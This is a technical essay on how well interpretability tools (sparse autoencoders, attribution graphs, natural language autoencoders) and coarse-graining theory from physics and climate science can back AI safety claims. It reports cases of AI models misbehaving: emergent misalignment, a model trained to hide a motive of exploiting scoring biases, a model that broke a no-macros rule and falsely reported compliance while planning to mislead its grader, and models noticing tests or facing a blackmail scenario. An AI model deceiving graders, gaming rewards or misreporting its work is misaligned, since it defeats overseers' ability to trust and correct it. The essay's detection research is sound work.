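In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁, the share of variance along the dominant direction, is about 99.9%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models where Delisle and Tan made this comparison, standard SAEs missed 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards cut this error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

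An SAE may also use many features to represent a direction that has little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 features to the direction with the most variance at one point in a network, although changing that direction affected the output only at the first token. A version trained to preserve the network's output used two features. Training an SAE only to copy activations does not take into account which parts of them the network will use.

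SAEs leave out less when they are trained on a narrower range of inputs. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. This is a practical gain for a developer making a claim about a medical chatbot, but it would be much less useful for a general chatbot, because SAEs trained only on medical text can't be expected to cover other topics.

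### What happens when an SAE replaces the activations

Explained variance does not show what the network does with the activations. The rise in loss when x̂ replaces x is a more direct test. Researchers often report it as loss recovered, which compares the rise with what happens if they replace all the activations with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}$$

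The share of loss that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers is measured against the loss when the layer's activations are set to zero. Zeroing a layer damages the network so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They considered that number misleading, so they also reported that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

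An SAE can recover 98.2% of the loss difference and still only match a network trained with a tenth of the computing power, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the activations that the SAE reconstructs are replaced with zeros. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of that difference gives a loss of 2.18. If the last tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.0, the SAE undoes all of that gain. The abilities a network gains late in training may be few or many, so the SAE doesn't necessarily omit 90% of what the network can do. But those late gains probably include much of what separates an advanced model from an older one, and they may include some dangerous capabilities.

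In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations in the small language model GPT-2 with an SAE's approximation changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding a random error of the same size. Engels and colleagues cite two later experiments that explain at least part of this result. When the comparison error pointed along the difference between two real sets of activations, instead of in a random direction, the gap disappeared. Networks seem to tolerate changes in directions that their activations rarely take, and an SAE's errors are mostly not in those directions. SAE errors therefore no longer look uniquely harmful, but a developer still can't treat them as random noise.

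Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a brief final stage of training, in which the SAE learns to match the network's outputs as well as its activations, reduces it significantly. Delisle and Tan's method of setting the dominant direction aside reduces it by up to 44%. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the network to suit the SAE. A developer who does this has a better description of a slightly different network, and must either release that network or show that the conclusions also hold for the original.

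### Persona features

SAEs have helped explain emergent misalignment despite what they leave out. In 2025, researchers discovered that further training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with about two million features to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

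The researchers recorded the features before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had grown most. They then tested features by adding or subtracting each one's direction while the model answered questions. They called the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common. The feature also separated the misaligned models from the others they tested. Further training on about 120 good examples was enough to make one misaligned model behave normally again.

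In some of the experiments, the feature's activity rose when only 5% of the additional training data was bad, even though the researchers' tests of the model's behaviour still found no misalignment. A developer could reasonably treat such a rise as a reason to investigate. But the researchers found the feature by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned, and a model could become misaligned in a way that doesn't involve the feature.

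### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Probes and SAEs describe what a layer contains at one moment, while an attribution graph also describes how a network gets from an input to an output. To build one, researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a few features to predict a layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. The researchers then calculate, for a single prompt, how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the final answer up or down.

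The graph represents whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as error nodes. Their effects on later features are known, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. Including these nodes makes the totals match the real network on that prompt. The graph also takes the network's attention as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the network attended to those tokens.

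*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with the help of a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it influenced the answer more than a competing feature for the tool's 492. This suggests that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it.

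Error nodes are involved in much of the computation. Researchers traced every path of influence from input to output in an 18-layer model and weighted each path by its strength. With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, 39% of the weighted influence passed through at least one error node. The share was 63% with separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of features.

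Much of that improvement may come from shorter paths. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while a second score, the share of influence on each node that comes from features rather than errors, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step had a 78% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them all about 40% of the time. At 80% and 2.3 steps, the figure is about 60%. These are close to the measured 37% and 61%, so the cross-layer transcoder probably explains each step only slightly better. Shi and colleagues also suggest that shorter paths account for the difference.

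### Several quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call whatever a description misses its "dark matter". Shi and colleagues found that the term covers several different quantities. The table shows the figures they collected, converted to amounts left unexplained.

| What the researchers measured | Network | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations in a middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
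| Variance of the activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
| Weighted influence that passes through error nodes | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts for which attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

Nobody can convert one of these figures into another, because a network may ignore much of its activations and depend heavily on a small part of them. The last figure depends on what its authors considered a satisfying explanation, and they called it hard to quantify precisely. A developer making a safety claim would want to know the probability that a description has missed a harmful behaviour, and none of the four figures measures that.

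### Natural language autoencoders

SAEs and transcoders describe activations with a fixed dictionary, which researchers then have to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces text that anyone can read. It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser V, receives the activations x for a single token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises the average squared error:

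$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2$$

Both models start as copies of the network under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer whose activations it has to rebuild. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received activations as input. The researchers therefore show Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text that stop at random points, and ask it to guess what a language model would be attending to. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. At this stage the NLA explains about 30 to 40% of the variance. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions for each set of activations, and training rewards those that lead to the best reconstruction. This raises the explained variance to between 60 and 80%.

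The remaining 20 to 40% is either missing from the text or in a form that the reconstructor cannot use. The objective also rewards any text that helps rebuild the activations, whether or not it is true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, rearranging their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

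They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description indicated that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model switch to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" in about half of the attempts. The description therefore captured part of the plan, though some of it may have been in other layers or tokens, or in the remainder.

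### NLAs in safety audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote anything in it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke an instruction not to use macros (reusable shortcuts in a program) and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but it wrote nothing about this.

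Evaluators also want to know whether a model realises that they are testing it, since it may then behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens from each test conversation and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

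No one can directly check whether a model believed it was being tested, so the researchers tried to change that belief and see whether the NLA measurement changed too. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the measurement rose or fell to match in all six evaluations where they tried both. They also rewrote the questions from 11 evaluations to sound more natural, and the measurement fell or stayed the same in each. This is good evidence that NLAs detect something related to awareness of testing, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

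One result suggests that NLA descriptions can miss a lot. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned its suspicion of being tested in fewer conversations than its own written remarks did. This is partly because only some tokens were sampled. If the model discusses its suspicion in 50 tokens of a 5,000-token answer, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions also failed to mention a test at tokens right next to the written remarks, so taking more samples would not fully solve the problem.

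The researchers ran a harder trial on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. With an NLA, the agent could find the motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not reliably help; they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

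### False statements in NLA explanations

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 against the text Opus was reading. The text supported about 64% of the statements about its general theme, 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those that gave specific details. Many of the false statements were close to the truth. For example, one named a particular chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and ignoring isolated details.

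These checks all test statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Statements about what the model believes or intends matter most for safety, and they could be more or less reliable than statements about the text.

Later in 2026, independent researchers tested how much NLAs depend on the guesses used to start their training. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. First they added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA learned to repeat the sentence, but the first 12% of reward training removed it completely. This was encouraging because it suggested that reward training removes material unrelated to the activations.

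In the next experiment, the researchers had Claude write deliberately false guesses and used these to start the training instead. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained NLA, but only 0.7% of its statements about the text were plausible. Even for the normal NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reward training, while its reconstructions improved.

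One possible reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode. In either case, a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. The problem may be less severe for larger models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate statements than these small NLAs did.

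When an NLA finds nothing, the compute it needs and the choice of layer also limit what a developer can conclude. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so covering a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In the trial with the hidden motive, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained on layers about two thirds of the way through the network often mentioned the model's individual habits, but not the scoring systems the model was trying to exploit.

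## When discarded detail can be ignored

A safety claim can be sound even if it leaves out a large part of a network's activations. A thermometer reading leaves out the position of every air molecule in a room and still shows whether the room is too hot. Mathematicians, physicists and climate scientists have worked out several demanding conditions under which a few coarse variables are enough. Nobody has shown that a large language model meets these conditions for a behaviour such as lying.

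### Two states with one label

Suppose a chatbot has three internal states, A, B and harmful, and the probability of its next state depends only on its present one (a Markov chain). It moves to the harmful state with probability 0.001 from A and 0.1 from B. A developer's description combines A and B into a single state labeled "safe".

During testing, the chatbot spends 99% of its safe time in A, so the chance of harm at the next step is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002. After release, different users bring out different behaviour, and the chatbot spends half its safe time in each state. The chance of harm rises to about 0.05, 25 times as high, although the label before each step is still "safe". Running more tests with the original mix would only have given the developer a more precise estimate of 0.002.

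Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, state the standard condition that rules this out. Let p_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j. A chain is lumpable if, for any two groups of states L_k and L_l, the sum

$$\sum_{j \in L_l} p_{ij}$$

is the same for every state i in L_k. In the example, A and B would have to be equally likely to lead to harm. The mix could then shift in any direction without changing the risk. For a language model, the fine state would be all the activations so far, and each group would contain every set of activations that shares a description.

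When the condition fails, the chance of harm depends on past labels as well as the current one. Suppose half of all conversations start in A and half in B, and each stays there until harm occurs. The chance of harm is 5% at the first step, 2.7% after ten safe steps and 0.15% after 50, because conversations in B tend to end early. The current label is "safe" each time, so a formula that uses only this label cannot give all three figures. A developer could improve the forecast by counting safe steps, but the count would be unreliable if a user's next message could move the chatbot from A to B.

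### Descriptions that are nearly good enough

Exact lumpability is rare. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) describes a looser version. The lumping error is the difference between two states in the same group in their total probability of moving to some other group, and a chain is ε-lumpable if no lumping error exceeds ε. The error in the chatbot example is 0.099. If it were 0.00001, no change in the mix of fine states labelled "safe" could alter the chance of harm at the next step by more than 0.00001, because that chance is an average of the fine states' risks and lies between the lowest and highest of them. To claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 per step for every possible mix, a developer would have to show that every fine state labelled "safe" has a risk below that.

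Small errors can build up over many steps. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, measure the total error by adding up the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the fine states. They prove that after k steps this total is at most

$$\text{initial error} + k \times \text{largest error per step}$$

An error of 0.0001 per step could therefore add up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The initial error includes any mistake about the mix inside a group. If a developer assumes 99% A and 1% B when the truth is half and half, the initial error is 0.98. With that error alone, the bound allows the estimated chance of harm to be wrong by as much as 49 percentage points, although the actual mistake in the example is about 5 points. The bound is correct but of little use to someone who doesn't know the mix.

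Finding good groups is also hard, because there are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 52 trillion ways to group 20. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup offer a shortcut that uses the eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and states that belong in the same group have equal entries in certain eigenvectors. But the shortcut requires the whole table, and nobody could write one out for a network with thousands of continuous activations per token. Researchers have to start with a description obtained in some other way, such as from a sparse autoencoder, and test whether the states it groups together behave alike.

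### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, distinguish three kinds of closure. They write X for the fine-scale process and Z for the coarse one. Informational closure means that

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If the two sides are equal, someone who knows every fine detail can predict the coarse future no better than someone who knows only the coarse past.

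Causal closure holds when every difference between fine-scale histories that affects the coarse future is visible in the coarse history. Anyone who sets the coarse variables can then control the coarse outcome without checking the fine details. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. Researchers can draw conclusions about interventions from this result only if they observe the fine-scale process completely, which is possible for a neural network on any given input but not for the atmosphere.

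Ordinary software is an example of causal closure. As *Emergence* (2025) explains, people can reliably control a computer by changing its program, whatever its individual electrons are doing. Engineers make this possible by designing circuits that push each voltage back towards one of two levels. Nobody designs a neural network so that its activations follow a researcher's description in the same way.

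Computational closure is a weaker condition for descriptions that label each fine state. To define it, Rosas and colleagues take the simplest machine that predicts each process as well as its own past allows. A description is computationally closed if merging states of the fine-scale machine gives the coarse one. They use a chain with four states to show how little this guarantees:

| State | Label | Next state, with equal chances | Next label |
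|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | 1 or 2 | Green |
| 2 | Green | 3 or 4 | Red |
| 3 | Red | 1 or 2 | Green |
| 4 | Red | 3 or 4 | Red |

If the chain is equally likely to start in any state, the sequence of labels looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The best prediction from the labels alone is always 50%, and the description is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the fine state knows the next label for certain. Suppose red stood for a harmful answer. A developer who saw only the labels would conclude that harmful answers occurred at random, but an attacker who could set the fine state could produce them at will.

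Rosas and colleagues note that a shift away from a system's usual mix of states can break computational closure but not informational closure. A claim about a released chatbot, whose conditions can change, therefore needs informational closure, the stronger kind.

Measuring informational closure on test data has a weakness, because mutual information is an average. In the earlier example, with 99% of the safe time in A, knowing whether the chatbot is in A or B reduces uncertainty about the next label by less than 0.005 bits. That is nearly a quarter of the total uncertainty, but a researcher could easily dismiss such a small absolute value. A description that gives every state the same label is perfectly closed, because its next label is always known, but it is useless. The coarse variables must therefore also include the behaviour that the safety claim is about.

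### What remains after removing a variable

Lumpability shows when a developer can ignore discarded variables altogether. A result from physics, named after Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, shows what has to replace them otherwise. A system with one coarse variable x and one discarded variable y illustrates it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx - \frac{y}{\tau}$$

Here a, b and c are constants, and τ is the time that y takes to fade when x is zero. Solving the second equation gives y in terms of its starting value and the past values of x:

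$$y(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\,y(0) + c\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/\tau}\,x(s)\,ds$$

Putting this into the first equation removes y exactly:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) + bc\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/\tau}\,x(s)\,ds + b\,e^{-t/\tau}\,y(0)$$

The first term depends only on the present value of x. The second is a memory term, because past values of x influenced y, which now influences x. The third depends on the initial value of y, which someone who sees only x cannot know. Physicists call this third term noise, although it is not random in this example.

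The Mori–Zwanzig result gives the same three parts for systems that are not linear:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = R(x(t)) + \int_0^t K(x(t-s),\,s)\,ds + F(t)$$

R is the part that depends on the present coarse state, K describes the memory, and F is the noise. The equation is exact, but calculating K and F is usually as hard as simulating the full system, so researchers have to approximate them.

Separation of scales makes the approximation easy. If τ is very short, the noise soon disappears and the memory covers only the last moment, during which x hardly changes. The equation becomes approximately dx/dt = (a + bcτ)x, so y only adds a correction, bcτ, to the constant a. If τ is long, the noise and memory terms both remain.

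In a neural network, the steps are layers instead of moments in time, and the discarded parts of the activations do not necessarily shrink from one layer to the next. A discarded component that halves at each layer falls to about a millionth of its original size after 20 layers, but one that grows by 20% at each layer becomes about 38 times as large. Most language models add each layer's results to the activations from the layer before, so a component tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it.

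Treating the noise term as random is also risky in a neural network, because an attacker can try thousands of prompts and keep the ones whose discarded component leads to a harmful answer. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, since no one arranges atmospheric eddies to make a forecast fail.

### Quasi-equilibrium and missing memory

Climate scientists have often handled the discarded variables by assuming that they adjust quickly to the coarse ones. In 1974 Akio Arakawa and Wayne Schubert proposed an influential version of this assumption for cumulus clouds, called quasi-equilibrium. Large-scale weather gradually makes the air unstable, and rising clouds quickly remove the instability, so the two should nearly balance. A model can then calculate the total effect of the clouds from the large-scale state, without memory or noise. Quasi-equilibrium corresponds to a very short τ.

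The climate does not have the gap between fast and slow processes that would make such an assumption safe in general. *Stochastic Climate Theory and Modelling* (Franzke, O'Kane and colleagues, 2014) describes how this creates memory. A Rossby wave, which can be thousands of kilometres long, may help a smaller weather system to form. The smaller system grows for several days without affecting the wave, and then begins to change it. In a model that includes only the Rossby wave, this change has no apparent cause unless the equations include the wave's state from days earlier.

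Small processes can affect large ones even when the two differ clearly in size. Franzke and colleagues describe experiments with two layers of liquid in a rotating tank. A large wave with two crests travelled around the tank indefinitely when there were no small waves, but sometimes changed to a wave with a single crest when there were small waves about a tenth as long. The researchers controlled the small waves by slightly altering the surface tension between the liquids, which did not directly affect the large wave. A computer model without the small waves reproduced the change only after the researchers added random noise.

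When a chatbot is close to the boundary between refusing a request and complying with it, a small component that the coarse-grained description discards could determine which it does, even if that component makes no difference in most conversations.

Coarse models can still work well for some purposes, such as matching long-run statistics, which is easier than predicting each event. Franzke and colleagues cite models with only 10 to 15 variables that reproduced many of the important statistics of atmospheric models with several hundred.

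### The grey zone

Quasi-equilibrium also requires enough clouds in each grid cell for their individual differences to average out. It fails in what modellers call the grey zone, where the cells are about as small as the processes that the formula is meant to summarise. Tsyrulnikov, Astakhova and Gayfulin (2023), in *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction*, give a simple calculation. If a cell contains N rising plumes of air on average, and the plumes are identical and occur independently, then

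$$\frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{typical random variation}} = \sqrt{N}$$

Suppose there is one plume for every 100 square kilometres. A cell 200 km across contains 400 on average, and the random variation is 5% of the average effect. The variation rises to 50% for cells 20 km across and 100% for cells 10 km across. A finer grid can therefore make a formula for the average less reliable, until the grid is fine enough to simulate the plumes directly.

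Another problem at these scales is that standard schemes assume rising air takes up a negligible part of each cell, as Gottwald, Peters and Davies (2018) explain in *A data-driven method for the stochastic parametrisation of subgrid-scale tropical convective area fraction*. Rising air can take up nearly all of a small enough cell.

In a neural network, the rough counterpart is whether the discarded detail consists of many small, independent contributions or includes a few strong ones. Many small contributions may largely cancel, but nothing cancels a single rare feature that triggers a harmful answer. Adding features to a description could capture most of the harmless variation and still miss that one, so the discarded detail can shrink without becoming more predictable.

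### Putting the randomness back

An ordinary parameterization gives one answer for each set of cell averages. At best, this is the average of all the effects that the unseen clouds might have. A stochastic parameterization instead picks one of the possible effects at random, so that repeated forecasts show how much the outcome could vary. A widely used method of this kind, the stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies scheme (SPPT), multiplies the formula's output P by a random factor:

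$$P^* = (1 + \kappa\,\xi)\,P$$

ξ is a random pattern that varies gradually across the map and over time, and κ sets its strength. Franzke and colleagues report that methods like this have made weather forecasts more reliable, mostly by widening a range of predictions that had been too narrow.

The scheme adds no random change when the formula wrongly predicts no convection, because P is then zero. Tsyrulnikov and colleagues point out that the real uncertainty may be large in this situation. A developer could repeat this mistake in a safety claim by assuming that the error in a "deception" score is proportional to the score. The estimated error would then be zero whenever the score was zero, even if the description had missed a lie.

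Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem of a changing mix either. In the chatbot example, a developer could replace the label "safe" with a random choice, 99% A and 1% B. This would reproduce the variation seen in testing, but it would still predict a risk of 0.002 after the true risk had risen to 0.05. The random choice is reliable only if, for the same coarse variables, the fine states have the same mix in the new conditions as in testing.

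Gottwald and colleagues tested this for tropical storms. They used radar observations from Darwin in Australia and Kwajalein in the Pacific, covering an area about the size of a climate-model cell at each site. Their method estimates how likely storms are to cover different fractions of the area at each speed of large-scale rising or sinking air. One version also uses a Markov chain to represent how storms develop over time. They fitted the method at one site and applied it to the other, where it reproduced the average, spread and lopsidedness of the observed distribution well. The match was not perfect, since storms were more active at Darwin when the large-scale air was rising weakly, perhaps because coastlines and varied terrain help set them off.

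A developer could run a similar test by fitting a description's error rates on one group of users and checking them on another. Success would be encouraging, but two tropical sites are probably much more alike than ordinary users and determined attackers.

### Renormalisation

Physicists also use renormalisation to find out which details matter. It removes fine detail a little at a time and tracks how the rest of the description changes. Each step coarse-grains the description by combining or averaging over the finest remaining detail, then rescales it by adjusting the units so that it can be compared with the previous one.

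For example, we can coarse-grain a list of independent random numbers from the same distribution by replacing each pair with its sum divided by √2, then repeating the process on the new list. Each step multiplies the mean by √2, leaves the variance unchanged and divides the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by √2. After ten steps, each number combines 1,024 of the originals, the mean has grown by a factor of 32 and the skewness has shrunk by the same factor.

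Physicists call a property relevant if it grows under this process, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. Here the mean is relevant, the skewness is irrelevant and the variance is marginal. If the mean is zero and the variance is finite, the distribution approaches the same bell curve whatever its initial shape. Many systems with different fine details can therefore behave identically at a large scale, which physicists call universality. The method doesn't require a gap between large and small scales, so it can work where quasi-equilibrium would fail.

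Whether a detail can be ignored still depends on assumptions. If every pair contained two copies of the same number instead of two independent numbers, the skewness would not shrink. Training a neural network may produce this kind of coordination, since it adjusts all the weights together to achieve a result.

### Scale-aware interpretability

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes applying renormalisation to neural networks. Researchers would start with a set of features, an ordering from fine to coarse, a measurable behaviour and an error tolerance. The method would return a smaller set of features, rank them by their effect on the behaviour and limit the effect of everything it discarded.

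The guarantee they want is that changes in the discarded directions cannot move the chosen behaviour by more than a set amount. If c is the coarse description, r and r′ are two possible remainders and X is the behaviour, this means

$$|X(c, r) - X(c, r')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all allowed } r \text{ and } r'$$

In the Markov example, c is the label "safe", r is either A or B, and X is the chance of harm at the next step. The smallest possible ε is 0.099, which equals the lumping error. Greenspan and colleagues call the guarantee "separation of scales", although it concerns the influence of fine details and doesn't require a gap between large and small processes.

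They also describe a weaker, probabilistic version, which they consider more achievable. It would limit the influence of discarded details given how fine and coarse features usually occur together. In the Markov example, the actual risk is within 0.001 of the estimated 0.002 for 99% of safe states, but that would stop being true if the mix of safe states changed. A worst-case claim needs the strict version and a way to calculate the bound.

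A detail can be relevant to one behaviour and irrelevant to another. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a sparse autoencoder feature representing scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others when the dictionary grows. The split hardly matters for counting conversations about science, but it probably matters for a claim that a chatbot never invents quotations from Einstein.

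Some networks have an obvious ordering from fine to coarse. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, determine the overall layout while the image is still very noisy and add textures later. Greenspan and colleagues consider them one of the clearest examples of behaviour that resembles renormalisation but does not match it exactly. Language models have several candidate orderings, including by the length of text that a feature depends on and by the strength of different patterns in the activations. These orderings may conflict.

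### Do neural networks have the right structure?

The proposal sets out a research programme and doesn't establish the guarantee for any real network. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They acknowledge that guarantees may weaken in realistic networks, that the largest networks may require too much computation, and that the right scale will mostly have to be found by experiment. They also see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that make renormalisation so powerful in physics. A fixed point is a description that further renormalisation steps leave unchanged, like the bell curve in the earlier example.

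Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, show what is possible in a simplified case. They likewise say that there is no agreed definition of scale for a neural network, so they make one by ranking the patterns a network can learn from strongest to weakest. They study very wide networks that are only weakly non-linear, and assume that the strength λ_k of the k-th pattern falls as a power of k. In the simplest version, after training on P examples, the network reproduces a fraction

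$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}$$

of the k-th pattern in the data, where κ measures the noise in training. If λ_k is 1/k² and P/κ is 10,000, the network reproduces 99% of the 10th pattern, 50% of the 100th, 20% of the 200th and 1% of the 1,000th. As in the climate, there is no gap that would tell a researcher where to stop.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues could still classify small changes to these networks as relevant or irrelevant. They had to modify the usual theory, partly because particles in physics mostly interact only with their neighbours, while the patterns in a network do not. This is good evidence that the idea can work mathematically outside physics. But their main results concern how a network's error falls as its training data grows, and a pattern that matters little for that error could still matter for a rare harmful behaviour. Large language models are also much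 further from linear than the networks in this theory.

Greenspan and colleagues also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. A standard model of a magnet shows how this can happen. The magnetisation m settles where the energy −rm² + um⁴ is lowest, which gives

$$m^2 = \frac{r}{2u}$$

for positive r and u. If coarse-graining makes u 100 times smaller while r stays the same, m becomes ten times larger. Setting u to zero because it is small would leave the energy with no lowest point, and the model would give no answer at all. A researcher who discarded features only because they shrank could make the same mistake.

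Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking for such failures by changing a network's activations only in the directions that a description discards, and measuring whether the chosen behaviour changes by more than the tolerance. A large effect would show that the description had left out something important, while a small effect would support the guarantee only for the inputs and changes that the researchers had tried. Causal abstraction, a related framework, compares the effects of changing a description with those of changing the network itself.

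## Testing a description by intervention and under new conditions

A formula can match recorded data almost perfectly and still cause a simulation that uses it to fail. Climate scientists therefore distinguish offline tests from online tests. Offline tests compare a formula's output with recorded data, while online tests run the formula inside a climate model, where each output affects later inputs. A description of a neural network also needs to be tested inside the running system. The network does not normally use the description when it runs, so researchers have to create this test by changing the network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts.

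### Accurate on recorded data, unstable in the model

In the late 2010s, several groups trained neural networks to replace the formulas for clouds and convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Beucler, in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-driven, and Interpretable Parametrizations of Convection*, describes a design in which a small, detailed simulation runs inside every grid cell of a climate model, and a neural network learns to predict the simulation's effects, mainly from the cell's temperature and humidity at 30 heights. The network learned from 42 million examples, was accurate on recorded data, and ran about 100 times as fast as the simulations it imitated.

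Some networks of this kind became unstable when they ran inside a climate model. In 2020, Noah Brenowitz, Beucler and two colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much a small change in temperature or humidity at one height altered a network's output at each height. They then combined these sensitivities with equations for gravity waves, the ripples that form when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its original level. For the unstable networks, the combined equations produced spurious travelling waves that kept growing. Adding random noise to the inputs stabilised one network, and removing inputs from the upper atmosphere stabilised another. Both then ran inside climate models for more than a month without crashing. This is encouraging, but climate projections cover decades.

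A simple calculation shows how a formula can score so well offline and still fail. Suppose a disturbance should shrink by 1% at each time step, but the formula makes it grow by 1%. The error at each step is 2% of the disturbance, so the formula accounts for 99.96% of the variance in the disturbance's next value. After 1,000 half-hour steps, or about three weeks, the real disturbance has almost vanished, while the simulated one is about 21,000 times its original size.

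A network can also fit its data well while relying on the wrong causes. Temperatures at different heights tend to rise and fall together, so a network can predict well by using the upper air as a stand-in for conditions below. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) found a network in which moisture high in the atmosphere appeared to influence moistening lower down, and they suspected that it had learned a correlation rather than a cause. Such a correlation may no longer hold once the network's output starts to change the air.

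### Failure in a warmer climate

Stephan Rasp and two colleagues trained one of these networks in 2018. According to Beucler and colleagues, it worked well in climates 1 to 2 °C warmer than its training climate, but made large errors in one 4 °C warmer. A later version obeyed conservation laws almost exactly and still made these errors.

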